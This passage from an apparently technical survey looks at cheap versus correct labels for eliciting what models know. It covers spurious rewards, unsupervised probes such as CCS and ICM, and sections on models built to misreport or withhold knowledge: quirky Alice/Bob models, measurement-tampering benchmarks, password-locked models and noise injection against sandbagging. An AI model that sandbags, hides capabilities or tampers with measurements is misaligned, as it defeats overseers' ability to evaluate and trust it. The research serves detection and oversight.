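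A developer could try to find the right split by experimenting on a small model. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a different split, between supervised fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning data. They tried five splits on models from several families. For most tasks, the splits that came within 10% of the best result covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. A split chosen using a small model came within 5% of the best result for a larger model in 94.3% of cases.

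Relying on Wang and colleagues' conclusions to choose between weak and correct labels would be risky. They didn't vary label accuracy, and they based their conclusions on budgets of at least 5,000 examples, a size at which Mallen and Belrose had already stopped buying weak labels. In the MMLU experiment, the best split also changed with model size, so a split chosen by testing a small model would have included too many weak labels for a large one.

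### What the experiment can't settle

Mallen and Belrose admit that it can be unclear whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or teaches it. They argue for elicitation because a few hundred examples or fewer often improved answers to unrelated questions. This argument is convincing for small budgets, but less so for the rise from 82% to 87% as the budget grew from $1,025 to $4,097, since thousands of correct labels could also have taught the student something.

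Mallen and Belrose tested only tasks with two possible answers. Writing a program or acting as an agent may be harder to elicit, because the model has to produce good behaviour before a label can reward it. Their datasets also aren't reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%, which matters when one missed flaw can let an attacker in. They suggest that good labels might matter more at that level of accuracy because they settle borderline cases, or less because the model already has a clear representation of the task.

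The most serious limitation is that people already know the answers to these questions. The researchers set the price of a correct label at $1, and they could use as many correct labels as the datasets contained.

### Oversight as a question of cost

Mallen and Belrose take their approach from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2024 that overseeing AI systems is largely a problem of cost. People could often judge a particular action by an AI given enough time, but an AI may take so many actions that investigating them all would be too expensive. Shlegeris suggested that if large models learn from few examples, it may be best to use far fewer labels and spend much more on each.

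Labels do seem to be the main cost. Wang and colleagues put human annotation at $0.50 to $1 per example, compared with at most $0.0003 for the computation to train on it. Several methods therefore try to buy expensive labels only where they are needed. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a procedure in which an AI model labels most of a dataset and experts label the items it is least certain of, with a guarantee on the overall error. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) claims a record score on a test of finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning, with only 6% of the annotation cost. However, its labels came from a powerful reasoning model, and a developer whose own model is better than every available labeller has no such source.

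For some purposes, labelling more examples is better than labelling each one more accurately. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that to find the better of two classifiers, it is best to collect one noisy label for each of many examples rather than several labels for each of a few. A developer choosing between two trained students could use this. But a mistake shared by all the labellers would favour whichever student copied it, however many examples they labelled.

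Paying more also doesn't guarantee a better label. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that human labellers may rely on AI assistance, so the quality of their work depends on how much effort the payment scheme encourages. Its scheme mixes in test items with known answers and pays a bonus for getting them right. Without such checks, a developer could pay an expert's rate for a weak label, but somebody still has to establish the right answers to the test items.

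### When no correct label is for sale

For some questions, a correct label may not be available at any price. If a program has a flaw that no team of experts could find, paying experts for 800 hours of work would raise the cost of the label without making it correct. A developer facing such questions can buy only weak labels, and in the table, results with weak labels levelled off at 74%.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Like Somerstep and colleagues, it finds that mixing a biased base model with biased weak labels does not generally lead to the truth, however much data there is. It proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties but describes the procedure as impractical.

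The developer could instead buy correct labels for a related task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their filter for weak labels on mathematics problems with known answers, then used it on harder competition problems. Only 69% of the labels that passed the filter were correct, compared with 95% on an easier set with a different teacher. The two students taught by the weakest model still made more than 90% of the improvement that correct labels would have given them. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the competition answers, whereas a developer who couldn't check would have to trust that the filter still worked.

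*REALM* trains without any labels known to be correct. It estimates each annotator's reliability from the noisy labels, so if most annotators make the same mistake, the few who get it right are likely to look unreliable.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to use the differences in quality among weak labels. During training, the model learns what evaluators of different quality would approve of. In use, the developer asks it to satisfy an ideal evaluator, better than any who took part in the training, in the hope that it will answer by drawing on what it knows. Christiano and colleagues' breaker would again reply that the model might simulate a very careful human instead. Telling the two apart would require at least one correct label for a question that even the careful human gets wrong, and by assumption nobody can supply one.

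## Training with random rewards or the model's own labels

If post-training only selects among abilities a model already has, a developer who can't buy correct labels might wonder how much labels contribute. They can test this by training a model on rewards unrelated to the right answer or on labels it produced itself.

### Rewards unrelated to the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and varied only the rule for rewarding its attempts. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The table shows how much it gained under each rule.

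| Which attempts earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Those with the correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Those matching the model's most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

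Labels that were always wrong produced 83% of the gain from correct ones, and random rewards produced 74%. Random rewards came within five points of the 26-point gain from one correct label, so that gain is not strong evidence that a few labels are enough.

Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly under every rule except random rewards. Two OLMo models improved significantly only when the rewards depended on correct answers, and Llama models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. However, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage or Method?* that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic task. They relate such differences to how well a model's existing abilities match the task.

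### How a random reward can change a model

Shao and colleagues used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, and GRPO gives each attempt an advantage,

A = (*r* − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where *r* is the attempt's reward and the average and standard deviation cover all 16. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the rewards are random, every attempt has an expected advantage of zero, so the upward and downward pushes ought to cancel out.

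They fail to cancel because of clipping, a safeguard against changing the model too much at once. If a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote the attempts, GRPO discards any push to raise it further but still applies pushes to lower it. If the probability has fallen by more than 20%, GRPO does the opposite.

A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach. Only its lower limit, 0.68, can take effect, and below that limit GRPO only pushes the probability up. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When they disabled clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve the model. Some runs got better by chance and others got worse.

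Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, where the model chooses between two actions that are equally good on average. GRPO pushed the model towards whichever action it had preferred at the start, while the standard algorithm REINFORCE did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied a model's output is.

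Qwen2.5-Math-7B happened to have a useful habit that training could strengthen. Before training, it wrote a Python program in 65% of its answers and then predicted the program's output, since it couldn't run code. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with Python to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that other changes, such as less repetition, may also have contributed.

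The model OLMo2-7B-SFT also used Python, in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers in ordinary language. Training it to use Python even more often can't help, because its Python answers are less accurate.

Donoway and colleagues' measure of how much a model takes from its labels has an expected value of zero when the labels are random. The Qwen results are compatible with that, because the improvement came from the algorithm and the model's habits, not from information in the rewards. A random reward can select a behaviour, but the developer can't choose which one.

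### Doubts about the gains

Some of the improvement may appear only because the untrained models' reported scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including "Spurious Rewards", and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than a properly tested untrained model. Better prompts and settings could have achieved the same gains in those cases without training. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples.

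Shao and colleagues' own tests support this objection. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, only two points less than training on random rewards did.

The model may also have seen the test problems in pretraining. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ends, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Random rewards had added 10.2 points on the previous year's competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random or inverted ones.

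*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The study of 29 GSM8K problems mentioned earlier found that a base model can also get such questions right by reasoning if it has more attempts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports using training data that its researchers believe does not overlap with Qwen's, but even if they are right, the model could still have seen the test problems.

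In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains without "genuine capability improvements". The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control in future experiments. Adding this control to Uzunoğlu and colleagues' AIME experiment would show how much of the student's gain depended on the labels.

### Finding answers that are consistent

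Rewarding a model's most common answer uses slightly more information than rewarding it at random, because it relies on the right answer being more common than any particular wrong one. Unsupervised elicitation, which steers a model towards correct answers without external labels, makes more use of how the model's answers relate to each other.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced an influential early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS doesn't change the model. It trains a linear probe to read the answer from the model's activations:

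1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from each "No" version, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there.
4. Let the probe give each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No".
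5. Adjust the probe to minimize the average loss over all questions.

For one question, the loss is

L = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence. Without it, a probe that gave every answer 0.5 would have a loss of zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

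CCS can't determine which answers are true, because swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ on every question leaves the loss unchanged. Someone has to supply this last bit of information. In tests, researchers often report whichever direction agrees better with the correct answers, but a developer without correct answers can't do this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features, not just truth, satisfy the consistency conditions that CCS uses. For example, a probe has a loss of zero if it answers "Yes" with certainty when a question has an even number of words and "No" with certainty when it doesn't.

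Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods like this probe seem to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. When they put a character's opinion in the prompt, for example, the probe could track agreement with the character instead of the right answer. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe.

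A language model can also simulate a typical human labeller, whose opinions are about as consistent as the truth. Training on human labels rewards reproducing the labeller's mistakes, which favours the human simulator, which answers as the labeller would, over the direct translator, which reports what the model knows. Training without labels removes that pressure but does not favour the direct translator either.

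### Finding labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tries to overcome this weakness with Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. ICM looks for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from the rest, then fine-tunes the model on them. The score of a labelled set D is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

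P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to label yᵢ for input xᵢ when its prompt contains the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked true. The constant α, which starts at 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. The second term is necessary because giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict.

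The paper illustrates this with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Labelling the statements that favour honesty and correct code as true gives a high score, because both follow from one concept the model has learned. The opposite labels are equally free of contradictions, but the model gives them a lower probability because they conflict with what it has learned about the meaning of "harmless". ICM therefore gets the bit that CCS lacks from the wording of the task, which a person has to write.

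Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the pair and choose the one with the highest score.
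4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T falls as the search continues.

With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

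The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on other labels:

| Task | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Human labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | – | 78.1% |
| Is an answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 81.9% | – | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% | – |
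| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | – | 80.5% |

On the first three tasks, even the best result from CCS was at least ten points lower than ICM's. The researchers at first thought their results were too good to be true, so they removed the labels from the files and repeated the experiments, and one of them independently reproduced the findings on another model.

The blog posts are the clearest case of weak labels doing worse than no labels. Five annotators got about 60% of the test questions right, and only 53.8% of the 48 examples they labelled for use in a prompt. Prompting the model with these labels did not bring out what it could do, while ICM nearly matched the results from correct labels. But 53.8% is barely better than guessing between two options, so labels from more accurate annotators might have worked much better.

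Alpaca can't show whether a model reports the truth or predicts what people would say, because it treats human judgments as the correct answers, as does Burns and colleagues' reward modelling. TruthfulQA is better evidence because its questions cover common misconceptions, though a model could also answer them correctly by predicting what a well-informed person would say.

ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors, despite the finding that systematic errors do more harm. The errors in ICM's labels follow the model's own understanding, so copying them may do little harm, whereas random errors contradict answers the model already had right. The researchers also put the labels in a prompt, which gives a model fewer examples than fine-tuning does for averaging out random errors.

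In a larger trial, the researchers used ICM with the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a reward model on the labels. An assistant trained with it scored about as well overall as one trained with production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. But the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they measure agreement with that model rather than the actual quality of the replies.

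The researchers also built a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined a user who prefers poems that mention the sun, but told Llama 70B only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun and the unlabelled poems contained no information about the user's taste.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. Many behaviours fit a limited set of labels, and the paper treats coherence as a way to choose the one most likely under the pretrained model. It argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available because it has learned from the largest sample of data. The paper also describes the whole training process as semi-supervised, although the search for coherence uses no labels.

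### Three harder conditions

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are too easy for these methods. In those datasets, no feature is more salient than truth, half of the examples are true and half false, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and used them to test prompting methods and linear probes on Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

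They used bootstrapped prompting, a related method that needs less compute, instead of ICM. In bootstrapped prompting, a model labels examples, sees those labels in its prompt and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found the resulting labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, trained with correct labels on the very simple task of judging which of two numbers is larger.

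The 8-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct. When the prompt added that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Most accuracies changed by less than five points when one solution had odd punctuation, and by less than two when its tense was changed. The researchers infer that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

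The methods had more difficulty with features that occur naturally. When the prompt asked whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, almost every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only ensembles, which combine the scores of many probes, did not. When the prompt asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better. So describing a concept in the prompt does not always make a method track that concept.

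Cluster-norm, an earlier method for removing distracting features from the activations, did not noticeably help when the researchers tried it with the professor's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposed the method, notes that after CCS has removed the most salient feature, the next most salient one is not necessarily knowledge.

**Unbalanced data.** A developer looking for malicious programs will mostly have harmless ones to train on. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, and some of the sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen safe sequence a better score than a randomly chosen malicious one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

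When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model, which reached 0.87. That probe isn't trained on those sequences, so their balance can't affect it. On the smaller model it scored only 0.67, below the 0.75 CCS scored with balanced data. Imbalance wasn't always harmful. On GSM8K, CCS did at least about as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but significantly worse when every solution was right.

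**Questions with no available answer.** The third dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that nobody can mark as correct or incorrect. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²),

where G and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, Var is their variance and μ their average. If the averages are equal and the mathematics scores have four times the variance, relative confidence is 0.8. If both sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 0.5.

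All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods scored below 0.6 with the larger model, including some that distinguished correct from incorrect mathematics well. Canavan and colleagues report in their summary of the study that bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS instead learned to distinguish mathematics from politics. They acknowledge that the mixture is artificial. A real set of hard research questions might not divide so neatly.

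Combining many probes, or adding easy labelled examples to an unsupervised loss, sometimes helped, but no method performed reliably on all three challenges. The researchers made the tests easier by using correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true". They didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the results don't show that ICM followed by fine-tuning, or training on weak labels, would fail in the same way.

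### Silent failure

Unsupervised elicitation is most useful when nobody has correct labels, but then nobody can check whether it worked. Canavan and colleagues call errors that go unnoticed in this way silent failures. Their example is a developer who uses such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. The method might track something other than lawbreaking for a long time, and the developer would find out only when it failed catastrophically.

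A method can score well on its own measure of success without finding the truth. CCS can reach its lowest possible loss on a feature unrelated to the truth, and any sufficiently natural concept gives ICM a coherent set of labels. A method's confidence doesn't show that it has found the truth either, if its confidence is as high for political opinions as for arithmetic.

A developer could first test the method on tasks with known answers, including some with deliberate distractions. Farquhar and colleagues propose sanity checks for this purpose. But a method that ignores a professor's opinion on school mathematics may still follow another feature in a different task, and the developer would have to think of that feature to test for it.

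### What a weak label adds

A small number of weak labels could reveal some of these failures. Suppose a method's answers to political questions track either the truth or political leaning, and the two are unrelated. The developer collects 100 labels that are 70% accurate, with independent errors. Answers that track the truth perfectly will match about 70 labels, and answers that track political leaning will match about 50. If the developer concludes that the answers track the truth when more than 60 match, they will be wrong about 2% of the time. At Mallen and Belrose's hypothetical price of ten cents per weak label, this check costs $10.

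The labels only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts the developer means, so they can be too weak to teach it anything about politics. They could do the same for the user who likes poems about the sun. A person who recognized that preference 70% of the time would supply information that coherence could not, provided that training made the model consider the sun at all.

Now suppose the labellers' politics influence their labels. Truth and political leaning agree on 50 of the 100 statements, and the labels are correct for all of these. On the other 50, the labels match the truth 20 times and politics 30 times. The labels are still 70% accurate, but they match politics on 80 statements. With these labels, the developer would reject a method that works and keep one that doesn't.

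Correct labels on easy questions can avoid this problem. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on malicious commands after training on comparisons between numbers, which anyone can label without error. However, it was among the methods that failed the other challenges, so training on correct answers to such simple questions doesn't reliably identify the truth either.

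## Tests on models built to misreport or withhold what they know

A student model that outperforms its small supervisor evidently didn't just copy it. But ordinary weak-to-strong experiments don't establish that the student could have copied it. If the student couldn't predict the supervisor's mistakes, it had no ready alternative to giving the correct answers.

To study models that misreport or withhold what they know, researchers train models that can give both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Because the researchers know which answer is right, they can see which one a set of labels brings out.

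### A model with two characters

For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Belrose and two colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". They fine-tuned each of eight base models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

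Bob's mistakes follow a rule. On addition problems, Bob takes the right answer to be the true sum with its first digit raised by one. The true sum of 14 and 23 is 37, so when the prompt claims that 14 + 23 = 47, the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob answers according to whether it lies east of Greenwich.

The researchers trained linear probes to read the correct answer from the model's activations in prompts with Alice, then tested them in prompts with Bob. They scored each probe by its AUROC at separating true statements from false ones. The floor was the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling was the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, so the right answer was usually still readable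 from the activations while the model was giving the wrong one.

In a harder test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. The share recovered varied by subject, from 92% for the sentiment of reviews to 40% for science questions. CCS, the unsupervised probe described earlier, recovered 54%. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts scored 0.86, so the model's activations contained most of the information that the best probe missed.

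Easy labels could rule out a probe that reads Bob's answers, because Bob is wrong about easy questions too. Such a probe would classify 14 + 23 = 47 as true, but the equation would be labeled false. A human simulator would still match the easy labels, because people get easy sums right.

A probe trained on the easy labels could learn to predict the answer the model is about to give rather than the correct answer, because the two are the same in Alice's prompts. In Bob's prompts, it would then report Bob's answer. Probes on the later layers sometimes did this, while probes on the middle layers mostly reported the correct answer. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on the kind of question it was trained on. This rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts, but they adopted it partly because they had seen how the layers performed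 on those prompts.

They also trained probes on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. In Alice's prompts, these probes did not switch to the model's correct output, which suggests that the model represented both characters' answers whichever name was in the prompt. So a developer whose labeller makes Bob's mistakes would get a probe for Bob's answers, even if the model knows the correct ones.

The same activations can also show when to distrust the output. The researchers fitted an anomaly detector to Alice's easy questions, without using any of Bob's. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. A developer could use such a detector to decide which questions to send to an expert, though it doesn't supply the right answer.

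### Trusted labels that fit both answers

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, made the trusted labels less informative. In their datasets, the rival answer is a set of measurements that agrees with the truth on every example that has a trusted label. The measurements differ from the truth only when something tampers with all of them so that they indicate success when the desired outcome has not occurred.

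One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond object in a list called a vault, and a "protector" and a "robber" then act on the vault. Three measurements check the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is safe, because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has overwritten the code for the other two measurements.

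Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, including those that tampering had falsified. They then tried to get it to judge the real outcome. They could use trusted examples, where the measurements were always right, and untrusted ones, where they had the measurements but not the real outcome. They tested whether the model could distinguish real successes from fake ones.

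| Question | Measurements | AUROC for predicting single measurements | Best result at spotting fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness and printed description | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | 0.92 | Better than the baselines, far from perfect |
| Does a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | Signs of those edits in the revised text | 0.84 | Better than the baselines, below the ceiling |
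| Is a program correct? | Results of its test cases | 0.77 | No better than the baselines |

The AUROC column shows how well the models learned the rival answer, not how well any method caught tampering. The ceiling is the performance of a probe trained on correct labels. According to the paper's main text, no method came close to this ceiling in the diamond results, but a summary table lists four that did.

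One simple baseline was to train probes only on trusted examples. On the stories, these probes tended to rank fake successes above real ones. Their training labels were all correct, but they came from simple stories without tampering, and what the probes learned from those was misleading on the other stories.

The method that did best on the stories and the edited texts uses conflicts between measurements. If the vault has the shine of a diamond but its description doesn't mention a diamond, something has probably interfered with the measurements. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish examples with such conflicts from trusted ones, hoping that it would also recognize tampering that had fooled every measurement. The method works without correct labels for tampered examples, but it requires several measurements, and failed tampering has to leave traces.

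A junior reviewer's verdict on a program is a single measurement, so there is no other measurement for it to conflict with. Adding a second reviewer wouldn't help much, because if the two disagreed, one of them would usually have made an honest mistake. The program dataset has the same problem, since a program can pass some tests and fail others simply by being wrong.

That dataset is also the closest to the situation of a developer who trusts human judgment only on short programs, because its trusted examples are functions of four lines or fewer. The failure there may show little, since even the models trained on correct labels did poorly. The task may have been too hard for them.

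Roger and colleagues wrote or generated all the tampering themselves and did not train an AI to tamper or avoid being caught. They also used correct labels for the untrusted examples to choose which methods to feature in the paper, so the published results may be somewhat better than a developer without such labels should expect.

### Restoring a locked ability

A model can also withhold an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. In coding, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers then tried to restore the ability by fine-tuning without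 the password.

A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in writing code, solving mathematics problems and explaining errors in code, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written solution is more informative than a one-letter answer and harder to memorize. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information.

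Demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. Training on a single difficulty level or branch of mathematics worked as well as training on all of them. Training on one part often worked even when each part had its own password. This is easy-to-hard generalization from a favourable starting point, because the model could already solve the hard problems and any demonstration of real skill contradicted its habit of imitating the weak model.

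The researchers also tried demonstrations from Llama 7B, which were often wrong. The unlocked models did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password, often by a wide margin, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. This is the paper's most important result for cheap labels, because the models were built to have the ability and weak demonstrations still didn't fully bring it out.

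How much weak demonstrations bring out matters for safety tests as well as for training. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If weak demonstrations bring out only part of what a model can do, such a test may underestimate the model's capabilities.

A correct demonstration can still be hard for a particular model to follow, so its usefulness depended on more than accuracy. On the task of explaining errors in code, reference explanations left the model well below its performance with the password, while samples from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it very close.

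One experiment in the appendix addresses imitation saliency, Burns and colleagues' worry that a student may already know how to imitate its supervisor. Greenblatt and colleagues gave some models a second password that made them imitate a supervisor of middling ability. They then fine-tuned these models on that supervisor's answers, without either password. The models matched the supervisor's accuracy faster and more closely than ordinary locked models did. In ordinary locked models, accuracy occasionally peaked slightly above its final level, and the second password made this effect even smaller. Early stopping therefore seems to help less when a student already knows how to imitate its supervisor, but the effect was too small for the experiment to show how much less.

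### When reinforcement learning fails

A developer can use reinforcement learning if nobody can write good demonstrations but somebody can recognize good answers. In the simplest version that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the locked model answered 640 problems in each round. They fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, breaking ties at random, and repeated the process up to 50 times.

This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors, provided the locked model sometimes got things right. If it solves 10% of the problems, all 64 answers it trains on can be correct. If it solves 1%, about six are correct and the other 58 are wrong answers chosen at random. If it solves none, all 64 are chosen at random.

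That is roughly what happened in mathematics. The 1-billion-parameter model was so bad at it that a locked model imitating it rarely or never produced a good solution for training to reinforce. Reinforcement learning also failed on models locked into producing random text. In both cases, the models would have given much better answers with the password, but those answers never came up during training.

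Reinforcement learning often reached high accuracy in fewer steps when the researchers first fine-tuned a locked model on a few demonstrations of intermediate quality. The demonstrations only had to get the model to make a serious attempt. The rewards, which were always correct, then separated good attempts from bad ones.

### Methods that don't depend on a supervisor's labels

Some other studies look for withheld knowledge without training the model on anyone's answers. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the parameters of models that researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. The noise often made these models perform considerably better. Such an improvement can reveal that a model is holding back, because noise should normally make a model worse.

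Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, but they recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal computation. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes giving a model a second persona that has access to the model's internal states and is trained to report what the model knows.

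These studies support the first step of the argument for cheap labels, because they show that a model's output can leave out things the model represents. They are much less relevant to the last step. Adding noise can reveal that a model is capable of more, but not which of its answers to trust, and a secret word is easy to check once someone has guessed it.

### How far the results carry over

The researchers installed all this concealment on purpose, mostly with light fine-tuning. Several comparisons suggest that it may be easier to undo than behaviour that arises over a long training run. For example, the researchers made the quirky models by training a small set of added parameters. When they trained all the parameters instead, the share of the gap that the best probe recovered fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model.

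Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a locked model on the weak answers it was already imitating slightly raised its accuracy on two of the four tasks. Those answers could not have taught it to do better, so the training must have weakened the lock. The effect was too small to explain why good demonstrations worked.

To see whether a lock present from the start of training would be harder to remove, they trained very small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. The models learned to apply every function correctly when given the password, and to leave the numbers unchanged for half of the functions when it was missing. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned the task first and acquired the lock later, though both needed few. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model with 18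 million parameters and 32 functions is a poor basis for estimating how hard it would be to remove such a habit from a large language model.

Locked models also make elicitation easier in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues trained them to do the task well with the password, which probably made the hidden behaviour more salient than an ability merely picked up in pretraining. They had also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so its answers gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point. Similarly, the quirky models had only two characters to represent. The researchers doubt that an ordinary language model keeps a separate record of what every possible character would say.

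The greatest difference may be where the rival answer appears. Bob gets easy questions wrong, and a password-locked model performs badly on problems its developer can check.

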